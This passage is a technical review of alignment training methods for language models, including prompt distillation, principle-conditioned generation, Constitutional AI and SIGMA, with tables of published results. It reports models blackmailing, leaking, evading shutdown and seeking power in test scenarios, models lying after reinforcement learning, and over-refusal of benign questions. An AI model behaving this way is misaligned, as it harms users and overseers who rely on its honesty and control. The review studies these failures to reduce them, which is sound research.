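Ye and colleagues tested their method on two system prompts that earlier work had optimised automatically. The medical prompt calls for careful, evidence-based answers to multiple-choice questions. The safety prompt is for classification, and the model must answer yes or no to whether a text is offensive or is hate speech, then explain its judgement. The safety results therefore don't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request in conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the teacher and student are the same size.

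| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

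On-policy distillation did better in five of the six comparisons. Each test had 500 questions, which gives every score a standard error of about 2 points, so only the two larger medical gains stand out from the noise. The two methods differ in both the source of the text and the direction of the KL, so the table can't show which difference mattered. The 30.7% score is odd for a yes-or-no task. The small Llama model may often have failed to answer in the required format, in which case much of its gain came from learning the format.

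Another experiment suggests that on-policy training damages other abilities less than off-policy training does. After the researchers distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the on-policy student scored about 4 points higher on the medical questions than the off-policy student. Accuracy on the medical task fell from 56.8% with a frozen teacher to 50.0% with a teacher that changed along with the student.

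*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that on-policy distillation made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more resistant to attacks than off-policy distillation did, while largely preserving its usefulness. This is some support for using on-policy distillation for safety in conversation. But the teacher was a different model that had learned safety in pretraining, so the experiment did not distill a prompt.

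Surprisingly, every student in the table beat the prompted teacher it was learning to imitate. The scores may be inflated, since the researchers averaged the three checkpoints that did best on the test. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran both tasks with newly optimised prompts and averaged the last three checkpoints instead. Their student beat the prompted teacher in only one of eight settings. They also added a new test, putting the prompt back after training. These are their medical results.

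| Model | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 |

Qwen3, the newest of the four models, gained nothing from distillation. The prompt had hardly helped it, and distillation can transfer only the prompt's effect.

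For the small Llama model, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The 14 settings tested also included games and mathematics, and in eight of them restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and made many correct answers wrong. This can happen because the training loss controls only how the student behaves *without* the context. Wang and colleagues add a second term to the loss that keeps the model's answers with the prompt close to its answers without it. This reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 settings, although they ran each experiment only once. A developer who trains on a constitution and also leaves it in the system prompt should test the model with and without it there.

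### A constitution in the teacher's prompt

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a safety constitution in the teacher's prompt and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. The win rates below compare the trained model with the original, so 50 means no change.

| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Score on a separate safety test |
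|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Reverse KL | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 50.8 | 45.9 | 68.5 |

Reverse KL made the model much safer and much less helpful, and adding forward KL undid most of both effects. We would expect this from the three-response example. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and why people consider them abusive, while the distilled model opened by saying it couldn't help.

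Reverse KL was only part of the cause. The teacher also wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers when the constitution was in its prompt, and the student exaggerated this tendency. Wen and colleagues argue that a safety constitution mostly specifies what to avoid, without describing a good answer. They therefore fine-tune the teacher first on a mixture of answers that follow the constitution and answers that stay informative, and they report that this improves both safety and helpfulness.

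*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses the problem by giving the teacher a context that encourages refusal when a request is harmful and one that encourages help when it is harmless. The researchers chose the refusal context by measuring how often each candidate changed the teacher's answer to a harmful request from unsafe to safe. This approach requires knowing in advance which requests are harmful, as did Meta's, which did not use its preprompts on ordinary questions.

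## Generating answers directly from written principles, compared with revising

Principle-conditioned generation is context distillation with written principles in the prompt. It uses the same inputs as a critique-and-revision loop and produces the same kind of training example, but the model reads the principles before it answers instead of after it writes a draft. Which order works better depends partly on how well a model can follow the principles while it writes, and models have become much better at this since 2022.

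### Dromedary's sixteen principles

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, turned LLaMA, a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, into an assistant called Dromedary. They wrote 16 principles, as Bai and colleagues had for the 2022 loop, but only one is mainly about harm. Most of the others concern the quality of an answer, such as reasoning step by step or admitting that knowledge is out of date. The procedure had five steps:

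1. LLaMA wrote 267,597 general prompts, starting from 175 tasks written by people. It wrote another 99,121 from 20 types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or may get wrong, such as questions about future events or the law.
2. The researchers put all 16 principles and five worked examples in front of each prompt, and LLaMA answered it.
3. They removed low-quality answers, which left 258,878 pairs of prompt and answer.
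4. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA on these pairs without the principles or the examples.
5. The new model's answers were too short, so they prompted it to write at length, collected 358,777 longer answers, and trained LLaMA again on those.

The worked examples in step 2 show the assistant choosing which principles apply. In one, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In its "internal thoughts", the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then answers that it can't predict who the president will be and names the one it knows of. The researchers deleted these thoughts before training, so they worked like the scratchpad in the addition experiment by Snell and colleagues.

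Sun and colleagues' whole project used fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. They point out that Constitutional AI needs a model already trained with RLHF, because the model has to follow instructions to criticise itself. In their method, LLaMA only had to continue a pattern of examples.

Dromedary was tested on about 50 pairs of answers each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and had to pick the better answer in each pair. It was also tested on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model's answers are true.

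| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 83% | 72% | 57% | 53% |
| Dromedary after step 4 | 91% | 86% | 74% | 74% | 57% |
| Dromedary after step 5 | 91% | 85% | 74% | 72% | 61% |

With 50 pairs per category, only the gain on harmlessness is clearly larger than the noise. The last two columns show that after step 4, 17% of Dromedary's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 4% of LLaMA's. Some of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from saying less, much as the first RLHF models became harmless partly by evading questions.

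The method may have caused the short answers. The principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, so the researchers limited each response, including the internal thoughts, to 256 tokens. They describe having to fit every rule into the prompt as a limitation compared with Constitutional AI, which needs only one rule at a time. This limitation mattered less for the successor, Dromedary-2, which they trained from Llama 2, a model with a longer context window, using better worked examples. Even without the lengthening step, Dromedary-2 performed better than its predecessor, although part of the improvement presumably came from the stronger starting model.

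### Deliberative Alignment and its successors

Dromedary learned from answers alone. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for reasoning models that also trains on the reasoning behind each answer. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, beginning with o1. The method works as follows:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Take prompts sorted by safety category, and put the part of the safety specification that covers that category in the system prompt.
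3. Have the model reason about the specification and answer.
4. Score the results with a judge model that can also read the specification, and discard the poor ones.
5. Delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
6. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge for the reward.

Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns what they are and how to apply them. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how a pornographic website can take payments untraceable by the police, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, recognises the cipher as a trick, and considers the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses.

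OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. This shows that the whole system worked, but o1 also differed from those models in reasoning before it answered, so the result is weak evidence of how well the training method works by itself.

OpenAI also argues that Constitutional AI uses its principles only to produce training labels, so the trained model never learns the principles. This is true of the 2022 loop, which trained the model only on prompts and revisions. But the problem comes from the choice of training data, and would not apply to a loop in which the model revised its reasoning to cite the principles and was then trained on that reasoning.

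Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, but their recipe is still used. *STAR-1* (2025) made it available outside OpenAI by writing a policy for each of eight safety categories, with an objective and rules for responding, and building a dataset of about 1,000 examples. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* has a model reason through detailed guidelines in several steps, keeps the results that follow them, and then removes the guidelines for training. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, add example cases to the rules and report less over-refusal and better resistance to attacks.

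### The same prompts and constitution, revised or answered directly

The SIGMA project at Apple and Johns Hopkins University comes closest to a controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues built their own training method, discussed below, and trained Qwen 3.6-27B on two simpler datasets as baselines. Both datasets used the same 14,976 prompts, which Qwen had written without access to the constitution. Half the prompts were meant to be benign and half to raise a safety problem.

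For the revision dataset, Qwen answered each prompt without the constitution, then criticised its own reasoning and answer against the constitution and rewrote both. For the direct dataset, Qwen answered each prompt once, with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to reason over the relevant sections and cite them. The researchers call these baselines Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, respectively. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on each dataset with the same settings.

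The table shows results on the agentic tests described earlier and two other tests. One has 76 scenarios that test whether a model will pursue goals such as evading shutdown. The other challenges the model's answers to 1,000 questions and counts how many are correct at the end.

| Measure (%) | Original Qwen | Trained on revisions | Trained on direct answers | SIGMA, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
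| Misalignment rate, average | 79.1 | 35.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Blackmail scenario | 92.3 | 22.3 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| Leaking scenario | 73.3 | 40.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Murder scenario | 71.7 | 43.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Score on harmful agent tasks | 22.6 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Score on benign agent tasks | 76.6 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| Pursues power-seeking goals | 56.6 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 19.7 |
| Correct after a challenge | 84.2 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 86.3 |

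Training on revisions more than halved the misalignment rate, but training on direct answers reduced it by much more. Each scenario ran 300 times, so the large differences on leaking and murder are not due to random variation between test runs. Training on direct answers also led to much less power-seeking. The model trained on revisions was hardly better than the original model on that test, and no better on harmful agent tasks or on questions where the user pushed back.

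On the agent tasks, the advantage of direct answers is less clear than it first looks. The model trained on them scored lower on harmful tasks, which is desirable, but it also scored lower on benign ones. Zhang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the benign score and 100 minus the harmful score. By this measure, direct answers scored 77.6 and revisions 76.1, a difference well within the margin of error. The direct data may have made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones.

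Revisions did better in only one of the three misalignment scenarios, blackmail, by about 8 points. That difference may not be meaningful, because results varied between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained SIGMA on datasets of four different sizes, the blackmail rate was 21.7% with the smallest, then 3.0%, 8.7% and 9.0% as they added data. Their margins of error cover variation in testing, but not variation from retraining the same model.

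### Why revising did worse

One possible explanation is that the drafts had few faults. Qwen 3.6-27B had already been through safety training, and nobody checked whether the prompts were difficult for it. In 2022, a helpful-only model wrote drafts that were mostly harmful, so revision changed them completely. If most of Qwen's drafts were acceptable, its revisions would have been close to what it already wrote, and training on them would have taught it little. This would explain why the model barely changed on some tests, but not why its misalignment dropped so much.

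Another explanation is that the two methods produce different kinds of reasoning. With the constitution in its prompt, Qwen worked out what to do by going through the relevant sections. With revision, it first reasoned without the constitution and then edited that reasoning to support a better answer. The edited reasoning may be a less useful example of how to reach a decision. SIGMA's training data also came from reasoning over the constitution, and the model that Zhang and colleagues trained with SIGMA could recite sections of the constitution word for word when they were no longer in the prompt. The researchers don't report whether the model trained on revisions could do this.

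Training on only the answers from each dataset would help separate these explanations. If the gap disappeared, the difference would lie mostly in the reasoning. This would take two more training runs and no new data.

The experiment also tested only one kind of revision, in which Qwen criticised its work once against the whole constitution. The 2022 loop used one short principle in each of four rounds, and Kutasov and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model only the relevant section. The experiment does not show how much revision would improve an answer that the model wrote with the constitution in context, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer using a current model.

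OpenAI's method includes a judge that filters the direct answers, but Zhang and colleagues left the judge out because every answer in their small pilot passed. This gives some indication that, on similar prompts, such a judge has nothing to reject when the model has the constitution in its prompt. However, the judge was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers, so it could have missed the same faults. An answer can also break no rule and still be a poor training example. Kutasov and colleagues greatly improved their results by rewriting answers that Claude had written with part of the constitution in its context.

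### What SIGMA changed

SIGMA's much lower misalignment rate is not evidence for direct generation over revision, because SIGMA also used better prompts and selected among many answers. Its supervised version works as follows:

1. Qwen writes 935 short scenarios covering 12 subject areas and three sources of trouble: a malicious user, malicious text in the model's surroundings, and a model with bad motives of its own.
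2. Qwen then acts as an agent that turns each scenario into a pair of questions differing in one important fact. It also writes marking criteria and sample good and bad answers.
3. Three automatic checks follow. The marking criteria must separate the good answers from the bad ones, they must agree with the constitution, and Qwen must fail at least one of the two questions when it answers without help. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and tries again.
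4. For each question that passes, Qwen writes 16 answers with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers keep the answer that best meets the marking criteria among those that fully comply with the constitution.
5. They remove the constitution and train Qwen on the reasoning and the answer.

The researchers ran step 2 eight times per scenario, producing 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 questions. The baselines had slightly more, so the amount of data doesn't explain SIGMA's lead. With only one pair per scenario, or at most 1,870 questions, SIGMA's misalignment rate was 9.8%, about the same as the direct baseline's with eight times as many prompts.

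Step 3 contains a small revision loop that revises the questions instead of the answers. To measure its value, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on the agent's first attempts at the questions, before any feedback. That model's misalignment rate was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% for the model trained on the checked and revised questions. Nearly all of the difference came from the blackmail scenario, so training noise may account for some of it. Still, the result suggests that a developer with spare computation might do better to improve the prompts than to revise every answer. The ablation by Kutasov and colleagues suggests the opposite, since rewriting the answers mattered far more than rewriting the prompts.

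### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on both sets of prompts with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt without the constitution, and Qwen judged them. For SIGMA, the reward was the share of marking criteria the answer met, multiplied by a score for following the constitution. The baseline prompts had no marking criteria, so their reward was the constitution score alone.

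| Measure (%) | Direct baseline, supervised | Direct baseline, reinforcement | SIGMA, supervised | SIGMA, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment rate | 11.6 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Score on harmful agent tasks | 15.5 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Score on benign agent tasks | 71.8 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Pursues power-seeking goals | 22.4 | 36.8 | 19.7 | 28.9 |

Supervised training did better than reinforcement learning on misalignment and power-seeking with both sets of prompts, and about as well on the agent tasks. This was probably because the supervised examples contained reasoning that Qwen had written with the constitution in view, whereas in reinforcement learning Qwen had to find good answers without the constitution. The result is encouraging for any method that produces supervised data, including revision. However, every run started from the original Qwen, so the experiment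 doesn't test supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, the order that OpenAI and Bai and colleagues chose.

Reinforcement learning had some advantages. The reward depended only on the answer, so it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues think this may leave the reasoning more useful to people who monitor it. The supervised model's score on graduate-level science questions also fell from 85.2% to 82.0%, while the reinforcement learning model scored 84.2%.

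### Writing to a principle is easier than judging by it

An older experiment is indirectly relevant to this choice. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained LLaMA model answer each prompt twice, once with a short description such as "harmless" next to the assistant's name and once with the opposite description. They labelled the first answer as better, trained a preference model on the pairs, and used it for reinforcement learning.

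The RLCD paper compares its method with context distillation, which is supervised training on the good answers alone, and with the second stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two ordinary answers. It does not test critique and revision. For each comparison, people rated 200 pairs of answers, dividing 9 points between the two methods, so 4.5 is a tie. The table gives RLCD's average score.

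| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness, 7B data | Helpfulness, 7B data | Harmlessness, 30B data | Helpfulness, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | 4.51 | 5.73 | 4.80 | 5.72 |
| Comparison by a model | 5.62 | 5.88 | 4.71 | 4.51 |

The column headings give the size of the model that produced the training data; the model being trained always had 7 billion parameters. With data from the smaller model, people saw no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and context distillation, but GPT-4 chose RLCD about 70% of the time. Comparison by a model did clearly worse. With data from the larger model, comparison by a model caught up, and on helpfulness it was much closer to RLCD than context distillation was.

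Yang and colleagues then had the model judge which answer in each of the same pairs was better, instead of relying on the descriptions used to write them. With the smaller model, GPT-4 preferred the original method on harmlessness in 86% of comparisons. With the larger one, this fell to 55%. Evidently the smaller model often couldn't recognise a harmless answer, even though it could write one when told to.

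Because a critique-and-revision loop relies on this kind of recognition, these results suggest that a weak model will do better answering with the principle in its prompt than looking for faults in a draft. The disadvantage had nearly disappeared at 30 billion parameters in 2023, so it probably matters little for current large models but could still matter for a developer working with a very small one.

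Putting a principle in the prompt does not guarantee a better answer either. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the answer from the good prompt is sometimes no better than the answer from the bad one, because models follow instructions imperfectly and sampling is random. Its method therefore adds a score from the model itself.

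### Cost per usable example

Direct generation takes one model call per example, direct revision takes two, and critiqued revision takes three. With reasoning models, the difference in tokens is also large. SIGMA's training examples averaged about 2,200 tokens of reasoning and 500 of answer. A loop that revises both has to generate roughly twice as many tokens, plus a critique.

Direct generation saves nothing if most of its answers are unusable. Let $s$ be the chance that an answer written with the principles in view passes a judge. Sampling and judging until one passes takes $2/s$ calls on average. A draft, a critique, a revision and a judgement take four calls. If the revision nearly always passes, direct generation is cheaper when

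$$\frac{2}{s} < 4, \qquad \text{that is, when } s > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Direct generation takes fewer calls per kept answer than direct revision, which takes three including the judgement, if more than two thirds of the generated answers are kept. Dromedary's developers kept 71% of their answers in 2023, and the pilot for SIGMA kept all of its answers. Judged only by the number of calls, direct generation is therefore better for most prompts.

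The average pass rate can hide a few prompts on which the model fails nearly every time. Suppose the model always complies on 90% of prompts but only 5% of the time on the other 10%. Its average pass rate is 90.5%, yet sampling until every prompt has a good answer takes an average of 5.8 calls per prompt, because each difficult prompt needs about 20 attempts. If a single direct revision can repair a failed answer, judging every answer once and revising only the failures takes about 2.2 calls per prompt.

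Developers often avoid this by dropping prompts whose answers all fail, as Zhang and colleagues did when none of the 16 answers fully complied. But these are the prompts from which the model has most to learn. Dromedary's filter removed 32% of the answers to questions designed to be difficult and 28% of the others. Revising failed answers can keep such prompts in the dataset.

Selecting from many samples can also take more model calls than revising. SIGMA generated 16 answers per question, then judged each one once against the constitution and up to eight times against the marking criteria, for a total of up to 160 calls. No published comparison tests revision with a similar number of calls.

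### When the draft is worth keeping

Revision is most useful when a draft has a specific fault but also much worth keeping. The wifi draft from 2022 had nothing worth keeping, since the revision replaced advice on hacking with a refusal. A model with the principle in its prompt could have written that refusal without a draft. Revision is more useful for a long plan with one unsafe step, because starting again could lose the good parts or introduce another mistake.

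A model may also be unable to apply every principle while it writes. When Bell and colleagues put 12 unusual principles in the prompt, revision still more than halved GPT-4.1-Mini's violations. With a plain constitution, there was almost nothing to correct. A developer with a few familiar principles can probably generate answers directly, while one with many unusual requirements will probably need to revise some answers.

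If the developer trains on pairs of answers, the draft can also serve as the rejected answer, which direct generation doesn't produce. RLCD gets its pairs without revising, but the model has to write a deliberately bad answer to every prompt, and a safety-trained model may refuse.

For a developer with a capable model, the evidence supports putting the relevant principles in the prompt, checking the answers with a separate judge, and revising those that fail. The main reason to revise answers that pass is the result from Kutasov and colleagues, which was obtained with Claude Sonnet 4. Before rewriting every answer, it would be sensible to train one small model on a current generator's original answers and another on rewrites of them, then compare the two models on tests unlike the training data.

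## How the model behaves after fine-tuning on its revisions, before reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence so far concerns the revisions themselves, or models that were trained further after learning from them. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the supervised stage alone by having people compare SL-CAI, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, with other models.

### Where SL-CAI stood in 2022

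Crowdworkers wrote the human side of each conversation and chose between answers from two models at every turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots (models saved at different points in training). Each comparison involved two snapshots, so the average snapshot was in about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, each Elo score would have a standard error of about 12 or 13 points. Choices within a conversation are related, so the true errors are larger, but the test could still detect moderate differences.

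SL-CAI was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the model trained for harmlessness through RLHF on human labels. It was less helpful than both. It was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model it started from.

The revisions may not account for all of the lost helpfulness, because SL-CAI learned to be helpful only by imitating helpful answers. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on those answers alone would show how much helpfulness is lost through imitation, but Bai and colleagues do not report such a model.

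### How the instruction to raters affected the ranking

Telling raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers can erase a cautious model's lead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose raters compare a cautious model with a franker one. In 20% of comparisons, only the cautious model's answer is harmless, so it wins. In the other 80%, both answers are harmless, and raters without this instruction choose at random. The cautious model then wins 60% of the time, a lead of 70 Elo points. Now suppose that raters follow the instruction, and that a quarter of the cautious model's answers in the second group are evasive and therefore lose. Its win rate falls to 50% and its lead disappears, although neither model has become more or less harmful.

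The model trained on human harmlessness labels had learned from raters who rewarded evasion, but the new raters penalised it. The model's harmlessness score fell during the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

SL-CAI probably benefited from the instruction, because the revisions it learned from were rarely evasive. It still scored lower on harmlessness, so the scores probably understate how much more often it said something harmful than the other model did. The instruction probably mattered less in the comparison between SL-CAI and the helpful-only model, which seldom refuses anything.

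### From canned refusals to explained ones

The paper's printed samples show the change in refusals most clearly. Asked for the best career path for a woman, the older model, trained on human harmlessness labels, replies, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". The constitutional model answers that it is any career she is passionate about and lists several fields. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older model again declines to respond, while the constitutional model describes racial disparities in policing, charging and sentencing. Neither question is a request for help with anything harmful. The older model does not evade every question; for example, it gives sensible advice to someone whose husband hits her.

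These samples come from RL-CAI, the model after reinforcement learning. The revisions, such as the one about wifi, already had this form, which is evidence that the change began earlier.

In a more recent comparison across five models, those trained by *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* refused about as often as the original models with the same principles in their prompts (3,179 times versus 3,224). But the share of refusals that were blunt, with no explanation or alternative, fell from 18.1% to 7.5%, and the share offering an alternative rose from 66.4% to 91.1%. The trained models had also been through reinforcement learning.

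Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested the two kinds of refusal with supervised training alone. They fine-tuned pretrained models about the size of Mistral 7B to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an explanation of the harm and a redirection. An instruction-tuned model wrote the explanations, and its system prompt included an instruction to analyse how and why the request was harmful. They then continued training the fine-tuned models on harmless data. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge rated as harmful when the models were given a separate set of harmful requests.

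| Source of the safety prompts | Fixed refusals | Explained refusals | Fixed refusals, after further training | Explained refusals, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3 | 28.8 | 74.8 | 58.7 |
| SorryBench | 23.9 | 10.5 | 86.5 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | 41.9 | 35.1 | 79.8 | 60.6 |

Explained refusals did better in every case and kept a lead of 16 to 19 points after further training. But with the SorryBench prompts, the share of harmful responses still rose by about 60 points, whichever kind of refusal the model had learned.

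The researchers argue that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it is unlike anything else the model writes. On a batch of four harmful prompts, the loss before training was 6.74 for a fixed refusal and 1.23 for explained ones, and the fixed refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large in the model's output layer. Explained refusals are also longer and refer to the request, and the researchers say they can't tell from this measurement how much each difference matters. If they are right, behavior learned from revisions should be fairly durable, since a language model writes each revision in response to a particular request.

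### A shorter search for reinforcement learning

How much exploration SL-CAI could save in reinforcement learning depends on how much it raises the probability $p$ that the model gives a good answer. A model needs $1/p$ samples on average to produce its first good answer, and the chance of at least one good answer in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average samples until the first good answer | 1,000 | 3.3 |
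| Samples needed for a 95% chance of a good answer | 2,995 | 9 |
| Chance that eight samples include a good answer | 0.8% | 94% |

The two probabilities are illustrative, because Bai and colleagues don't report how often each model gave a thoughtful refusal. With eight samples per prompt, the first model would produce no thoughtful refusals to reinforce on 99 out of 100 prompts.

The effect on training time can be even larger than the table suggests. Suppose that training controls one number $\theta$, the log-odds of a good answer, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other. The average reward is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Training that follows this slope changes $p$ at the rate

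$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Going from probability $a$ to probability $b$ takes time $\int_a^b \frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2}$. Going from 0.1% to 30% takes about 1,009 units, and going from 30% to 90% takes about 17. In this model, a supervised stage that raises $p$ from 0.1% to 30% saves more than 98% of the reinforcement learning time needed to reach 90%.

A real preference model can give a slightly less harmful answer a slightly higher score, so training can improve the model step by step before it produces a perfect refusal. Reinforcement learning can also work without a supervised stage, as it did for the RLHF models. The exploration argument is therefore that a supervised stage shortens reinforcement learning, and the argument is stronger when good answers are rarer at the start.

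### What reinforcement learning added

The second stage used about 1.28 million prompts, four times as many as the supervised stage. Bai and colleagues reused the supervised stage's prompts and added 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 requests for help, all written by a model.

RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both RLHF models, without losing much helpfulness. The version whose feedback model reasoned before comparing answers was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without reasoning. A separate automatic measure scored harmfulness on 256 answers to each of 64 difficult prompts. By this measure, both versions became steadily less harmful during training, starting from SL-CAI, while the helpful-only model became more harmful during its own training.

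Some well-known faults of Constitutional AI appeared when reinforcement learning ran for too long. They include the reassuring boilerplate described earlier and excessive harshness towards people who asked harmful questions. In one published example, the model responds to "Can you trust Asians?" by explaining why the question rests on a stereotype and then suggesting that the person try therapy.

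Part of the harshness probably came from overconfident labels. A feedback model that reasons first usually reaches a definite answer, so it gives that answer a probability close to 1. Training on those labels produced more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the model's behaviour. Supervised training on revisions uses no such labels, so this cause can't affect SL-CAI. The revisions could still be moralising, as in the grocery-store conversation.

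In the more recent *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the Tulu model beat the original model in 64% of comparisons after supervised training alone, even when the original was prompted to criticise and revise its answers. Reinforcement learning raised this to 80% with the original 8-billion-parameter model as the judge during training, and to 87% with a stronger judge. In the SIGMA experiment, however, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on several tests.

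### Four starting points, one course of reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a better starting point still produces a better model after reinforcement learning. They prepared four snapshots of a model in the same class as Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest, and trained each with the same reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness.

Three of the four snapshots began with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on generated text, such as blog posts about Anthropic's constitution, that resembles pretraining data. All four then had supervised training on conversations.

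| Snapshot | Documents about the constitution | Supervised data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chats and agent tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and other benign uses |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality answers focused on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

The snapshots that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed ahead throughout it on the agentic misalignment tests, tests of adherence to the constitution and a light version of the automated alignment assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that these snapshots showed more admirable behaviour as well as less misbehaviour. In a related run on a model of the same class, a scaled-down version of the usual training did not correct a poor start, as the agentic misalignment rate fell only slightly before levelling off.

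This is good evidence that early alignment training can have a lasting effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of revised answers. Every snapshot trained on high-quality answers had also trained on documents, which have a large effect by themselves. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Comparing snapshots 2 and 3 comes closest to isolating the effect of the supervised answers, but their datasets differ in subject as well as quality. Kutasov and colleagues also don't say how much of the high-quality data came from rewriting. A cleaner test would add two snapshots trained without documents, one on first answers to a set of harmlessness prompts and the other on rewrites of those answers.

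### When later training pulls the other way

The reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports an experiment in which the reward pushed against the earlier training. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution, using documents, supervised answers and, in some runs, reinforcement learning. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems.

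The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests at first and to 82% after 60 training steps. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and nearly matched the original model after 120. A model whose constitution contained no rule against harm learned the bad behaviour about as slowly, so the delay didn't come from that rule. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65% after 120 steps.

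Training on the constitution also changed how the models justified their behaviour. They reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same reinforcement learning. Evidently, a model that has learned reasons for good behaviour can also use them to argue for an exception.

Reinforcement learning can undo part of a supervised gain even when it rewards answers that follow the constitution. In the same project, the models lied less on a test of factual questions after the document and supervised stages. Their rate of lying returned close to its original level after reinforcement learning with a judge that scored answers against the constitution, including its rule on honesty.

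Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effects of document training can be just as fragile. They taught models to assign crews to trading ships in a fictional world, either by a charter of rules or for maximum profit. A model trained on documents about the charter, and then on examples in which both motives led to the same choice, followed the charter 90% of the time when the motives conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter about as much in conversation.

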